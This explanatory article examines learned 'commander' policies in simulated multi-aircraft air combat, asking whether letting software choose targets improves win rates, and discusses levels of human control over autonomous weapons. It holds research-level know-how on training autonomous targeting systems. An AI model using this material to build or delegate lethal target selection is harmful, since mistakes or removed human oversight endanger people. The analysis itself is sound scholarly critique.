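# Learned commanders in autonomous air combat: should they choose the target or only whether to fight?

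## What is a learned commander, and which decisions can it be given?

A learned commander is software that gives each simulated combat aircraft a high-level order, such as attack or escape. Other software carries out the order by steering the aircraft and firing its weapons. Both are neural networks that learn their tactics by practising in a simulator, rather than following rules written by a programmer. When several aircraft fight on each side, an order to attack does not specify which opponent. The designers can leave that choice to the commander, a fixed rule or a person.

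### Policy, reward and training in simulation

Learned commanders come out of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software finds out by trial and error which actions pay. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the standard account. Time runs in steps. At each step the software (the "agent") observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the surroundings return a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a mapping from states to actions or, more exactly, to a probability for each action the agent could take. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return from time t is

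G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The designers have to express everything they want through that reward, and in air combat the natural reward is rare. An example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. Eight teams entered agents, each of which flew a simulated F-16 against a single opponent. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's entry, report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that an aircraft did damage only while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of the attacking aircraft's nose. An untrained policy may never reach that position, in which case it gets no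 reward to learn from.

Two common remedies are reward shaping and curriculum learning. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes both from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the simulator. Reward shaping adds small, frequent rewards for partial progress, such as pointing the nose closer to the opponent. It speeds up learning, but it can also reward behaviour nobody intended, and it narrows the agent's search because the designers have written in part of the solution. Curriculum learning starts the agent on an easier task and raises the difficulty as it improves. Pope and colleagues used both. Their agent began against easy scripted opponents, and once it won more often than it lost, they added harder ones, including earlier versions of itself, a practice called self-play.

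Training takes a great many fights, so it is done in simulation. The AlphaDogfight simulator ran much faster than real time, and a lost aircraft cost nothing. Even so, Pope and colleagues needed up to a month of computing to reach the best performance of one of their flying policies. The simulator also made the task easier than the real one by supplying the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude at every step, with no sensor error.

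### Why the work splits into two levels

The AlphaDogfight agents set aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times per simulated second, and at that rate tiny errors build up. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth when run on a different model of graphics processor. In some fights, these differences compounded enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

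Tactics move at a slower pace, and a policy that has to do both jobs is hard to train. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone with a control step of 0.03 seconds, which makes 1,000 decisions in a thirty-second mission. If the mission fails, the learning algorithm has to determine which of those decisions caused the failure. Discounting adds to the difficulty. Pope and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99 throughout. At fifty decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away is then multiplied by 0.99 to the power of 500, which leaves about 0.7 per cent of its original value. At ten decisions a second, it keeps about 37 per cent. A level that decides less often can therefore learn from more distant consequences, with no other change to the method.

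The usual way to build the slower level is to give it options. In the definition that Klissarov and colleagues use, an option consists of the states in which it may begin, a policy that acts while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability that it ends in each state. The commander picks an option, a low-level policy flies the aircraft until the option ends, and the commander picks again. A time limit or an event such as the loss of an aircraft can end an option.

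The two levels also need different information. A low-level policy needs little more than the angles and distances between two aircraft to get behind an opponent, while the decision whether to attack depends on which other aircraft are nearby. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) compares this with military organisation, where individual units make the quick decisions and higher levels plan with information from all of them.

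Another reason to limit a commander to a few orders is that the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of aircraft. In *BVR Sim*, an open simulator for long-range air combat, Sun and Tan (2026) let a policy choose at each decision among 15 heading changes, 15 altitude changes, 9 speed changes and whether to fire. That makes 4,050 possible commands for one aircraft and more than 16 million combinations for two. A commander that chooses among three orders for each aircraft has nine combinations for two.

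The split has drawbacks. A fixed menu of options can leave out the best behaviour. For example, a commander that has only "fight" and "escape" cannot send one aircraft out as a decoy. An order can also remain in force after the situation that justified it has changed. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a badly matched hierarchy can learn more slowly than a single policy, or settle on worse behaviour. Whether the split helps depends on how well the designers chose the options, which in air combat they have mostly borrowed from pilots.

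### The AlphaDogfight selector

Lockheed Martin's entry was an early and well-documented example. Pope and colleagues trained three low-level policies, each with its own shaped reward. The first manoeuvred for the "control zone", the region behind an opponent's tail from which the opponent cannot dislodge its pursuer. The second, an aggressive shooter, took the close shots that do the most damage, head-on if necessary, even though this left it exposed. The third, a conservative shooter, held any position from which it could keep scoring, even if it scored little. The team then froze all three policies and trained a selector to choose, ten times a second, which one should fly.

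Switching between styles helped the selector win. In 100 simulated fights against the aggressive shooter flying alone, the version of the selector that went to the finals won 65 and lost 16. Against the conservative shooter alone, it won 62 and lost 26. Both opponents were policies on the selector's own menu, so most of its margin must come from changing styles at the right moments. The true margin is probably slightly smaller, since the team picked this version for its results in these same tests.

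At the finals in August 2020, the Lockheed Martin agent came second to one from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor. Heron's agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. These were gun fights in a simulator that gave the software perfect information, so they showed only that a learned policy could out-fly a very good human in that setting.

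They could not provide evidence about choosing a target, because there was only ever one opponent. The selector chose how to fight it. With more than one opponent, a person or a program must also decide which one to fight.

### Where the commander sits in an attack

An attack has five steps: someone or something must detect an aircraft, identify it as hostile, select it as the target, manoeuvre into a position to shoot, and fire. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, similarly lists identifying targets, selecting them, and determining whether and when to engage them as separate functions. It says that militaries already use autonomy in each.

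A learned commander works in the middle of this sequence. It decides whether an aircraft attacks and, if the designers allow it, which enemy to attack. Low-level policies handle manoeuvring and firing. The research mostly leaves out detection and identification because the simulator does them. In *BVR Sim*, for instance, the description of each aircraft given to the policy includes its team. "Target selection" in these experiments therefore means choosing among aircraft already correctly labelled as enemies. A real system would have to identify enemies first, and a mistake there would carry over into the commander's choice.

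The choice of target matters more at long range. In combat within visual range, or dogfighting, positions change quickly, information about the opponent is good, and an aircraft that has picked a poor target can turn towards another. Beyond visual range, aircraft fight by radar and long-range missile. According to Sun and Tan, a pilot or policy must then save energy, judge whether a radar track is good enough to act on, ration missiles, support a missile already in flight, and evade incoming ones. Many of these decisions are irreversible. In one of their simulations, a missile launched from about 16 nautical miles at a target flying straight took 28 or 36 seconds to arrive, depending on its guidance method, so a poor choice of target at that range wastes a missile and perhaps half a minute.

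### A ladder of delegation

Designers can hand over more or less of the attack. Five arrangements matter here, in order of how much they leave to software.

1. A person names the target, and the software flies the attack.
2. The software proposes a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
3. The software decides whether each aircraft attacks or flees, and a fixed rule supplies the target. The common choice is the nearest-opponent rule, under which an attacking aircraft goes for whichever opponent is closest. Software on this rung is an attack-or-flee commander.
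4. The software decides whether to attack and also picks which opponent. This is a target-choice commander.
5. The software also picks the manner of attack or the weapon.

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) built and compared commanders for the third and fourth rungs in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Swiss study of team dogfights. *BVR Sim* is close to the third rung. Its policy decides when to fire, and ordinary program code picks the target from those the radar is tracking and the weapon from those the aircraft has left. The match is only approximate because the policy also sets the aircraft's course, which affects what the radar can track.

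Real designs do not always follow the order of the rungs, because a designer can give a commander control over how to attack without control over the target, or the reverse. The same Swiss group's later paper, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), uses a more realistic three-dimensional simulator and gives the commander three orders to choose from: defend, engage (get into position behind the enemy) and attack (go for the kill). The commander cannot choose the opponent, because the policies that fly the aircraft observe only the nearest enemy. It therefore has part of the fifth rung without the fourth, much as Lockheed Martin's selector did.

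The ladder adapts five levels of human control set out by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired a committee campaigning for limits on robotic weapons. His levels run from a person who deliberates about each target to a program that attacks with no human involvement. At the level just short of full autonomy in his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded that level so that a person supervises the program and can override its choices and abort the attack. Both scales measure how much control the person keeps, and neither distinguishes a program that chooses the nearest aircraft by a fixed rule from one that has learned how to choose among targets, which is the difference between the ladder's third and fourth rungs.

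Sharkey's levels do capture whether anyone is watching, which the ladder leaves out. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, which is true by definition on the first two rungs. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The upper three rungs allow either this arrangement or no supervision at all. A weapon supervised in this way can still be autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, because the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes systems that an operator can override.

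A system's rung therefore depends on how the commander's output is used as well as on the commander itself. If a target-choice commander's picks go to a screen and the system holds fire until a person presses a button, the same network moves from the fourth rung to the second. But Lockheed Martin's selector issued ten orders a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. A person could approve only a decision that lasts longer than a single order, and the choice of target is the obvious candidate.

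## How does a commander that picks targets work inside?

The target-choice commander in the Swiss study can give each aircraft one of three orders: escape, attack the nearest opponent, or attack the second-nearest. Selmonaj and colleagues presented a first version of the system at a conference in 2023, and their extended version of May 2025 added the comparison with a commander that cannot choose its target. The work is a joint project of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

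The commander's stated purpose is to explore preset combat scenarios in simulation, cheaply and with nobody at risk. The researchers want it to produce a "course of action", a series of decisions that leads to success in a given scenario. They do not propose to install it in an aircraft. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods for explaining such policies and names strategic planning and training military personnel as uses.

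SUPSI, one of the two universities behind IDSIA, says it has long worked with the Swiss defence ministry to develop trustworthy defence technology based on AI. Selmonaj and colleagues have begun connecting the agents from their later three-dimensional system to VR-Forces, a popular defence simulation tool, and they plan to use mixed teams of human pilots and learned agents for training.

### The simulator and the two aircraft

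The 2025 study uses a two-dimensional simulator in which every aircraft flies at the same constant altitude, so none can trade height for speed. The simulator tracks only each aircraft's speed and direction. All fights take place within visual range, and the policies receive exact positions and angles.

Each team has at least one of each of two aircraft types, AC1 and AC2. AC1 is modeled on the Dassault Rafale, a French fighter. AC2 is a slower version without rockets, but its cannon reaches more than twice as far.

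| | AC1 | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum turn rate | 5° per second | 3.5° per second |
| Speed | 100–900 knots | 100–600 knots |
| Cannon cone, angle | 10° | 7° |
| Cannon cone, range | 2 km | 4.5 km |
| Chance of destroying an aircraft in the cone | 70% | 85% |
| Rockets | yes | no |

A rocket destroys any aircraft it gets within about 10 metres of, and flying into the edge of the map is also fatal. At these turn rates, AC1 needs 36 seconds to reverse direction and AC2 needs 51. An aircraft that has to turn far to face its target therefore can't attack for some time, which is one reason the choice of target could matter.

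### The fight and escape policies

Each of the two aircraft types has one fight policy and one escape policy, shared by all aircraft of that type, so there are four low-level networks. At each step, a policy selects one of 13 heading changes (from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right in 15-degree steps) and one of nine speeds. It also determines whether to fire the cannon and, on AC1, a rocket.

The fight policy observes its own aircraft, one opponent and the nearest friendly aircraft. During its training, the opponent it observes is always the closest one. It earns nothing for merely approaching. A kill earns

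R(kill) = α + (c_max − c_rem) / c_max

where α is the angle between the opponent's nose and the direction to the attacker, scaled so that 180 degrees counts as 1. An attack from directly behind therefore pays the most. In the second term, c_rem is the remaining ammunition and c_max the maximum. Selmonaj and colleagues describe this term as a way to encourage efficiency, but as printed it grows as the ammunition runs down, so a kill pays more after a lot of shooting. The formula and the description do not match.

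The policy loses 2 points if an opponent destroys its aircraft, 2 if its aircraft destroys a friendly one and 5 if its aircraft leaves the map. A kill earns at most 2 points, so an aircraft that shoots down two opponents and then flies off the map still ends with a negative total. The researchers chose the values with that case in mind.

The escape policy observes the two closest opponents, and its reward consists only of those three penalties, so the best total it can reach is zero. The 2023 version also gave it a small bonus at every step for staying more than 13 km from opponents and a small penalty for coming within 6 km. For the 2025 version, the researchers tested a bonus and penalty ten times larger and rejected them. An aircraft could collect so much by keeping its distance that its total might stay positive even after an opponent shot it down, and aircraft trained this way survived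 for slightly less time. When the bonus also required high speed, more aircraft flew off the map.

The behavior of the fight and escape policies does not always match their names. An aircraft under an escape order can still fire, although it gains nothing by doing so. In replays, the researchers also saw aircraft flee under the fight policy, for example when their own side had many more aircraft than the other. They consider this a failure, because only the commander should decide to flee, and they suspect that the policy had too little training in lopsided fights.

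### Five levels of training, then a freeze

The fight policy learns in fights of two against two, against opponents that become harder over five levels:

1. Opponents hover at a fixed position.
2. Opponents move and fire at random.
3. Opponents follow a script. Each turns towards the nearest aircraft by a partly random amount, fires more readily the better its aim, and sometimes flees.
4. Opponents fly the policy learned at level 3.
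5. Opponents fly a mixture of policies from earlier levels.

The time limit rises from 200 steps at the first level to 400 at the last. Opponents also carry more ammunition, with 400 cannon rounds against 200 and eight rockets against five. Level 5 uses a mixture of opponents to stop the policy from specialising against a single style. In the instructions that accompany the code, *Heterogeneous Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2023) define that mixture as the level 3 and level 4 fight policies plus the escape policy. The escape policy trains first against the scripted opponents and then against the finished fight policy.

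The researchers use an actor-critic method throughout. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates the reward still to come. The critic receives information about all the aircraft, but only during training. After training, each policy acts on its own limited observation. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far one update can change a policy, which keeps training stable.

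The researchers then freeze all four low-level networks and train the commander in three-against-three fights. Both sides now carry equal ammunition, and the opponents have no commander. Whenever the commander gives new orders, the program sets each opponent to fight with 75 per cent probability and otherwise to escape.

Freezing the policies gives the commander a stable task, because an order has the same kind of consequences throughout training. But the commander adapts only to these particular policies, so a new fight policy would probably require retraining the commander. In the fight policy's own training, any opponent it could not observe was farther away than the one it was attacking. When the commander orders an attack on the second-nearest opponent, the fight policy has to pursue it without observing the nearest one, which it has not practised.

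### An order as an option

In the formal model, each order is an option τ = (I, π, β), where I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the low-level policy and β is the probability that the option ends in each state. In the Swiss system, I is in effect every state, since the commander can give any order at any time. It can even choose an opponent that is no longer in the fight as a target, though it receives a penalty for doing so. β is 1 if one of a few listed events has occurred and 0 otherwise. If no event ends the option, a separate limit stops it after ten steps.

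The commander has three options but only two policies to carry them out. "Attack the nearest" and "attack the second-nearest" both activate the fight policy and differ only in which opponent's position, speed and angles the program puts into the policy's observation. Choosing a target therefore means changing the input to a network already trained to attack.

Because options vary in length, the commander's task is a semi-Markov decision process, which means that the time between decisions is not fixed. In the paper on the three-dimensional system, Selmonaj and colleagues write this out most clearly. After each order, the simulation returns the next state and the number of steps k that the order lasted, and the commander receives the sum of the rewards that arrived in the meantime:

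R(order) = r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(t+k)

The 2025 study sets the discount factor γ to 0.95 for every policy. If the discount applies once per decision, a reward 20 decisions ahead keeps about 36 per cent of its value. Twenty decisions span 20 steps for the fight policy but up to 200 for the commander.

### What the commander observes

The standard commander is a shared one: a single policy that the program calls separately for each aircraft. At each call, it receives 34 numbers:

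- the aircraft's own position, speed and heading (4 numbers);
- for each of the two nearest opponents, its position, speed, heading and distance, and five angles that describe how the two aircraft point relative to each other (10 numbers each);
- for each of the two nearest friendly aircraft, its position and distance, and two angles (5 numbers each).

The list omits several things that a human flight leader would want to know. It doesn't include remaining ammunition, so the commander can order an attack by an aircraft that has nothing left to fire. It doesn't include aircraft type either, so the commander can't tell an opponent with rockets from one without, unless its speed reveals the difference. In a fight of three against three, the list leaves out the third opponent until one of the others is gone.

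The commander's orders to the other aircraft are not on the list either. If it has just sent one aircraft after an opponent, its input for the next aircraft doesn't include that order. It can infer the order only from where the friendly aircraft are and which way they point. Any division of targets within the team therefore has to come from what the policy learned in training, when the critic could observe every aircraft. The commander does have a short memory, provided by a gated recurrent unit, a network component that carries over information from earlier moments. In Selmonaj and colleagues' tests, commanders with this component did better than those without it.

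The researchers also built a global commander, a single policy that takes the observations of all the aircraft as input and issues all their orders at once. It can coordinate targets directly, but it works only for the team size it was built for, whereas the shared commander can direct any number of aircraft.

The number of opponents on the list can also vary. The 2023 commander sensed three opponents and chose from four orders, while the main 2025 version senses two and chooses from three. The 2025 study compares sensing two opponents with sensing three.

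### The commander that may only attack or flee

For each aircraft, the attack-or-flee commander ("noOpt" in the 2025 study) can activate only the escape policy or the fight policy against the nearest opponent. It receives the same observations as the target-choice commander ("Opt"), trains against the same opponents and uses the same frozen policies, but has fewer orders to choose from. With three aircraft, it has 8 possible combinations of orders, compared with 27 for a target-choice commander that senses two opponents and 64 for one that senses three.

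With two-opponent sensing, a target-choice commander can give every order an attack-or-flee commander can, plus an order to attack the second-nearest opponent. Any difference in their results must therefore come from that extra order, its effect on what the commander learns, or chance differences between training runs.

The target-choice commander identifies an opponent by its rank in distance. The same order can therefore refer to a different aircraft a moment later if two opponents have swapped ranks or one has gone down.

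### The commander's reward

The commander earns 1 point when one of its aircraft destroys an opponent. It loses 1 when one of its aircraft is gone and 2 when one leaves the map. As reward shaping, the researchers add the assessment reward, a small bonus or penalty for each order depending on the geometry at that moment. It relies on the off-nose angle, the angle between the direction an aircraft is pointing and the direction to another aircraft. (Pilots call it the antenna train angle.) The rules are:

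- +0.1 for ordering an attack on an opponent that is less than 5 km away and less than 15 degrees off the aircraft's nose;
- +0.1 for ordering escape when an opponent less than 5 km away has the aircraft within 15 degrees of its nose, while the aircraft points more than 30 degrees away from that opponent;
- −0.1 for naming an opponent that is no longer in the fight;
- 0 in all other cases.

The total is

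R(commander) = R(kill) + R(destroyed) + R(boundary) + R(assessment)

In the 2023 version, the commander got the bonus for any attack order given while an opponent was close and at a good angle, even if it had picked a different opponent. In the 2025 version, it gets the bonus only if it picks the opponent that meets those conditions, so the bonus directly trains target selection. This complicates the comparison between the two commanders, because an attack-or-flee commander doesn't pick a target. Its bonus presumably depends on the nearest opponent, but the definition covers only the commander that picks targets.

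The bonus is also a rough measure of a good attack. The commander can earn it at five kilometres, which is beyond the range of either cannon. It also earns the bonus for attacking an opponent head-on. In the researchers' tests of the fight policy, most of the remaining losses happened when two aircraft faced each other and fired at the same time.

It is less clear whether the commander is penalized when one friendly aircraft shoots down another. Selmonaj and colleagues state that they left this penalty out of the formula for the commander's total reward. Yet in their overview of the training, they write that the commander learns from its own reward combined with the low-level rewards, which include a 2-point penalty for destroying a friendly aircraft. The 2023 paper has the same inconsistency. The formula is probably the better guide, because the omission is explicit and specific. If so,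 the commander may still lose a point for the aircraft that was shot down, but it loses nothing more because a friendly aircraft fired the shot, which matters when interpreting any friendly-fire figures for this system.

### When a new order comes, and how long an order lasts

An order lasts at most ten steps. Three kinds of event end it sooner:

- the loss of any aircraft, on either side;
- one of the commander's aircraft coming within 5 km of the edge of the map;
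- an aircraft on either side having an opponent less than 5 km away and less than 15 degrees off its nose.

When an event involves one aircraft, the commander gives new orders to the whole team. The 2023 version used a 6 km margin at the edge and also triggered new orders when two opponents closed in on one aircraft.

These events may be very common. On the commander's 50 by 50 km map, the 5 km strip along the edges makes up 36 per cent of the area. The printed algorithm checks for events after every step. If a condition counts as an event for as long as it holds, not just when it first arises, the commander gives new orders at every step during close combat. The assessment reward could then build up quickly, since keeping an opponent in front of the nose for ten steps would give as much reward as shooting it down.

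The length of a step in seconds is unclear. Selmonaj and colleagues give "typically 0.1 seconds", which would make the longest order about one second. The instructions for the public code, IDSIA's *HHMARL 2D* (2023), list the main settings but no step length. The code was last updated in September 2024, before the extended study.

Judging by other numbers in the study, the step is probably longer than 0.1 seconds. At 0.1 seconds, the 200 steps of the first training level would last 20 seconds. In that time, an AC2 at top speed covers 6.2 km, and its cannon reaches another 4.5 km. But the teams start in opposite halves of a 30 km map. If their random starting positions are spread evenly over each half, two opposing aircraft are on average at least 15 km apart, so most AC2s could not reach a motionless target before time ran out. A three-against-three fight of 500 steps would last 50 seconds,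 slightly less than an AC2 needs to turn around. A step of about one second would fit much better. The longest order would then last about ten seconds instead of one, which might give a person enough time to check it, while one second hardly would.

Orders are even shorter in the three-dimensional system. Its simulator advances by 0.01 seconds per step, and Selmonaj and colleagues limit each order to 15 executions of the low-level policy, or 0.15 seconds if the policy acts at every step.

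### One decision for one aircraft

Here is one decision with invented numbers. A blue AC2 is flying east at 500 knots near the middle of the map. The three red opponents are in these positions:

| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Red 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the blue aircraft | 3.0 km | 4.2 km | 15 km |
| Angle off the blue aircraft's nose | 70° | 3° | 40° |
| Angle of the blue aircraft off the red one's nose | 10° | 170° | 60° |

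Red 1 is close and almost pointing at the blue aircraft. Red 2 is straight ahead and flying away, so the blue aircraft is behind it. Red 3 is not in the commander's observation because two others are closer.

The program calls the commander for this aircraft, and the network turns its 34 numbers into a probability for each order, say 25 per cent for escape, 5 per cent for attacking Red 1 and 70 per cent for attacking Red 2. Escape and attacking Red 2 would each earn an assessment reward of 0.1, while attacking Red 1 would earn nothing. Escape would earn the reward because Red 1 is within 5 km and has the blue aircraft 10 degrees off its nose, while the blue aircraft points 70 degrees away from Red 1. Attacking Red 2 would earn it because Red 2 is within 5 km and 3 degrees off the blue aircraft's nose. Since these two rewards are equal, the choice between escape and Red 2 depends on what the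 commander has learned about how such positions usually end.

Suppose the order is to attack Red 2. The program activates the AC2 fight policy and gives it the data for Red 2. The policy's observation no longer includes Red 1. Red 2 is already inside the cannon's cone and range, so the policy fires, with an 85 per cent chance of destroying it. If the shot succeeds, the commander receives 1 point for the kill and 0.1 for the assessment, and the loss of an aircraft triggers new orders for the whole blue team. Red 3 is now the second-nearest opponent, so the same order that meant "attack Red 2" would send the aircraft after Red 3, 15 km away. If the shot fails and Red 1 destroys the blue aircraft before the next order, the commander receives −0.9.

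An attack-or-flee commander would have the same 34 numbers but could not order an attack on Red 2. Its attack order would send the aircraft after Red 1, the closer opponent, which is 70 degrees off the nose. An AC2 needs 20 seconds to turn that far, and Red 1 is already nearly in position to fire. Its other order is escape. The aircraft could still shoot at Red 2 while escaping, but training never rewarded the escape policy for doing so. If Red 2 had been closer, both commanders could have ordered the same attack.

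## Does choosing the target win more fights, and why?

In all eight comparisons in Selmonaj and colleagues' 2025 study, a commander that could pick targets won more simulated fights than one that could not. The best target-choice commander won 63.7 per cent of its fights, and the matching attack-or-flee commander won 53.5 per cent. Most of the extra wins replaced draws rather than losses. The opponents had no commander, so the result may not hold against a capable enemy.

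### Sixteen commanders in eight pairs

The researchers trained one commander for every combination of four design choices: shared or global, sensing two or three opponents, with or without the assessment reward, and with or without target choice. Each of the 16 commanders then fought 1,000 three-against-three fights of up to 500 steps. A team won by destroying all its opponents. If both teams still had an aircraft when time ran out, the fight was a draw.

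The two sides had equal equipment and the same fight and escape policies. Each aircraft carried 300 cannon rounds, and each AC1, the more agile of the two types, also carried eight rockets. The sides differed only in the source of their orders. The opponents received theirs at random, as in training, and were told to fight three times in four.

The 16 commanders form eight pairs, and the two commanders in each pair differ only in whether they can choose the target. All figures are percentages of fights won, lost and drawn, in that order.

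| Commander | Opponents sensed | Assessment reward | With target choice | Attack or flee only | Gain in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | yes | 63.7 / 16.2 / 20.1 | 53.5 / 18.4 / 28.1 | +10.2 |
| Shared | 2 | no | 55.9 / 20.2 / 23.9 | 48.9 / 21.1 / 30.0 | +7.0 |
| Shared | 3 | yes | 48.2 / 26.3 / 25.5 | 43.3 / 28.6 / 28.1 | +4.9 |
| Shared | 3 | no | 47.4 / 26.7 / 25.9 | 42.7 / 28.2 / 29.1 | +4.7 |
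| Global | 2 | yes | 59.1 / 16.5 / 24.4 | 53.4 / 18.2 / 28.4 | +5.7 |
| Global | 2 | no | 60.6 / 16.6 / 22.8 | 54.3 / 17.9 / 27.8 | +6.3 |
| Global | 3 | yes | 59.9 / 16.9 / 23.2 | 48.8 / 17.4 / 33.8 | +11.1 |
| Global | 3 | no | 55.5 / 18.8 / 25.7 | 42.7 / 19.1 / 38.2 | +12.8 |
| Average | | | 56.3 / 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.5 / 21.1 / 30.4 | +7.8 |

Selmonaj and colleagues published the win, loss and draw rates. The last column, the last row, and the other averages and error estimates below come from simple arithmetic on their figures.

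Target choice raised the win rate by 4.7 to 12.8 percentage points, which is a useful gain, but most of the commander's advantage does not depend on it. Selmonaj and colleagues noted in 2023 that two equally equipped teams without commanders should win about equally often. In the first pair in the table, the attack-or-flee commander's win rate was already 35 points above its loss rate, and target choice raised that margin to 47.5 points. Across all eight pairs, the margin averaged 27 points without target choice and 37 with it, so about three quarters of the advantage was present without target choice. The attack-or-flee commander in the first pair ordered attacks about as often as its opponents made them, so its advantage probably came from attacking at better moments.

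### Most of the extra wins replaced draws

The average gain was 7.8 points, of which 6.5 came from fewer draws and 1.3 from fewer losses. A team whose commander picked targets was more likely to finish off its opponents before time ran out, but only slightly less likely to be wiped out.

The value of turning draws into wins depends on the mission. It is large for a team that has to clear the sky of opponents. If a team only has to keep the enemy busy or stay alive, a draw may be good enough, in which case choosing the target adds almost nothing.

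The number of draws also depends on the time limit, which the researchers set. If the drawn fights had continued until one side was gone, and had split between wins and losses in the same proportion as the finished fights, the best target-choice commander would have won about 80 per cent of its fights and its attack-or-flee counterpart about 74 per cent. The gap between them would have shrunk from ten points to five. This estimate is rough, because some drawn fights may have involved aircraft with no ammunition left and might never have ended.

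The group's later three-dimensional simulator gives some idea of what happens when fights have more time. Selmonaj and colleagues let test fights run ten times as long as training fights, because the larger battles otherwise ended mostly in draws. With the extra time, their best commanders won 90 per cent of three-against-three fights and drew 3 per cent, even though they cannot choose a target. In ten-against-ten fights, they won 83 per cent and drew 6 per cent. These win rates are not comparable with those in the 2025 ablation, because the aircraft, weapons and opponents all differ. But a feature that works mainly by preventing draws can't add much when few fights end in draws. The researchers did not repeat the comparison between the two kinds of commander in the new simulator.

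### Could the gain be luck?

One source of luck is the test fights, which have random starting positions, aircraft types and opponents. With 1,000 fights for each commander, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 2.2 percentage points. The gain of 10.2 points in the best pair therefore has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14.5 points. Even the smallest gain, 4.7 points, is slightly more than twice its standard error.

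The evidence on losses is weaker. No pair shows a reduction larger than its margin of error, but losses are lower in all eight, so a small real reduction is likely.

Training is the other source of luck, and 1,000 test fights do not reduce it. A network starts from random values and learns from random fights, so training the same design twice gives two different commanders. Selmonaj and colleagues report no repeated training runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of common mistakes in applying deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, warns that a policy from a single training run may be an outlier.

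Comparing methods on only a few training runs can easily mislead researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis by Agarwal and colleagues that compared methods on a set of Atari games, with five training runs per method. More than half of such comparisons showed a benefit that was only noise. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs per method were too few to show which method was better for most of the training period.

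How many runs would be enough depends on how much the results vary from one run to the next. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gain, the usual formula for the number of runs of each design is

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

This allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, σ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain required 16 runs of each design. If commanders varied as much, detecting a 10.2-point gain would require four runs of each design, and detecting a 7.8-point gain would require seven.

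Results in simulated combat can vary much more than that. In *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Wu and Wu (2025) trained teams for battles in the video game StarCraft II, with five runs for each setting. The standard deviation of the win rate was more than 15 points in half of their 18 baseline settings. If commanders varied that much, a ten-point gap between a single pair would mean very little.

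The eight pairs make up for some of the missing repeats, because each pair compares two separately trained commanders. If target choice had no effect, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead in all eight. The gains are also close together, with a standard deviation of only 3.1 points. If each commander's win rate varied by 15 points from run to run, the gains would vary by about 21 points, and some would probably be large losses. Luck in training therefore seems to matter much less here than in the StarCraft battles. Treating the eight pairs as repeats of one experiment gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 10 points for the average gain.

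They aren't true repeats, however, because all 16 commanders appear to use the same four frozen low-level networks. If this fight policy is bad at reaching opponents behind it, for example, target choice would help it more than it would help another fight policy. The 63.7 per cent is also the best of 16 results, so luck probably contributed to it. The average gain is more reliable than the ten-point gain in the best pair.

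Repeating the experiment would not take much computing. In the three-dimensional system, training a commander took up to 30 hours on a 32-core processor, and the two-dimensional simulator is simpler. IDSIA published its code with instructions for changing the number of opponents the commander senses, the size of each team and how often opponents fight. A convincing repeat would also retrain the low-level policies several times.

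### Did the assessment reward create the gain?

The assessment reward could have biased the comparison, because it gives a target-choice commander credit for picking sensible targets. The commander's success might then reflect the designers' knowledge more than anything it learned on its own.

The gain from target choice probably doesn't depend on the assessment reward. Target choice raised the win rate by an average of 8.0 points in the four pairs trained with that reward and 7.7 points in the four trained without it. Commanders could evidently learn to use the choice from kills and losses alone.

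The reward helped the best design, the shared commander with two-opponent sensing and target choice, which won 63.7 per cent of its fights with the reward and 55.9 per cent without. Its attack-or-flee counterpart also improved, from 48.9 to 53.5 per cent. With three-opponent sensing, the reward made almost no difference to the shared commander.

Selmonaj and colleagues write that the reward generally helped shared commanders and hurt global ones. Their figures support the claim about global commanders only for two-opponent sensing, where the global commander lost about a point. With three-opponent sensing, the global commander gained 4.4 points with target choice and 6.1 without.

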